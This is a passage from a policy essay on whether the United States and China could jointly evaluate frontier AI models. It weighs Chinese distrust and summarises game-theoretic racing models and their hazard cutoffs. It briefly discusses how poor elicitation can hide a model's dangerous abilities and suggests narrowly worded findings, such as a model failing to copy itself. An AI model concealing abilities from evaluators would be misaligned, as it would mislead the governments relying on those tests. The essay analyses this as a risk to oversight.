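Chinese officials can reasonably suspect Washington's motives. Geopolitechs points out that safety reviews would slow American releases and let Chinese models catch up, so Washington has a commercial and strategic reason to want similar reviews in China. But a government that truly feared loss of control would also want both countries to adopt them, so the proposal alone doesn't reveal the motive. Chinese officials could learn more by asking whether the United States would submit its own models to the same tests.

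Chinese experts also worry that joint evaluations could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Chu's remarks will not reassure them, because she said that without talks the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument is the most likely to win over an American hawk, but a Chinese security official could quote it as a reason not to take part.

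A third Chinese concern is that American promises may not last. Congress or a new president could abandon an agreement after China had made concessions, and then use China's disclosures as evidence of noncompliance. Some analysts also fear that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations.

American experts in the unofficial talks reply that a catastrophe starting in the United States would quickly reach China. They add that the two countries could cooperate on testing and standards without sharing their core models. These points answer the charge that cooperation is a favour to Washington, but not the concern that American promises may not last, since no official can bind a future Congress.

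*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why such distrust matters even when both sides know the danger. In its model, two firms would each stop if the other did, but each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. More transparency can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon see its rival stop can wait for confirmation before stopping itself, so neither wants to go first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Shared test results could show the two governments how dangerous their models are, but not whether the other had stopped.

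### What if the tests find low risk?

A joint "safe" verdict could speed up the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed, g. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

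The firms' choices depend on the "effective hazard", a measure of how risky racing is. It has two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is how much a firm gains from its own progress and β is how much it loses from its rival's progress. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing, or pacing themselves to match safety |
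| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

Two governments that put the hazard at 0.9 could hold back together. If a joint report persuaded them that it was only 0.4, they would stop holding back. This might be acceptable if the report was accurate and remained so, but its tests would cover only existing models, and a race would produce untested ones.

The report might also be wrong. In the earlier illustration, a cautious government that lowered its estimate from 15% to 5% would decide to rush. If the evaluators had missed an ability and the true chance was still 15%, the government would expect to gain 0.5 when it stood to lose 0.5. Such mistakes are a particular problem for findings of safety, because poor elicitation can hide an ability. A joint mistake could mislead both countries, while separate tests would give one institute a chance to catch what the other had missed.

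Reporting only on public models would leave another gap. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. Sharing results on internal models would therefore help both countries hold back, but those results would also best show each country where it stands in the race.

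Even a finding of high risk may not slow anyone by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to spend 25% of its computing power on safety reduces that chance to about 54%. A common limit on research speed lengthens the transition to 69 months and reduces the chance to about 4%. The model's inputs come from a scenario, not from measurements, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

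The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. A shared US–China assessment would have the same weakness if neither government decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. It could still change what a government believes about the risk, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

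The two countries would have to publish reassuring results too for their alarming ones to be credible. They could reduce the danger of a "safe" verdict by wording it narrowly. Evaluators could report that named model versions failed to copy themselves under stated conditions, and that the finding would lapse when a developer released a stronger model or someone found a better way to draw out the ability.
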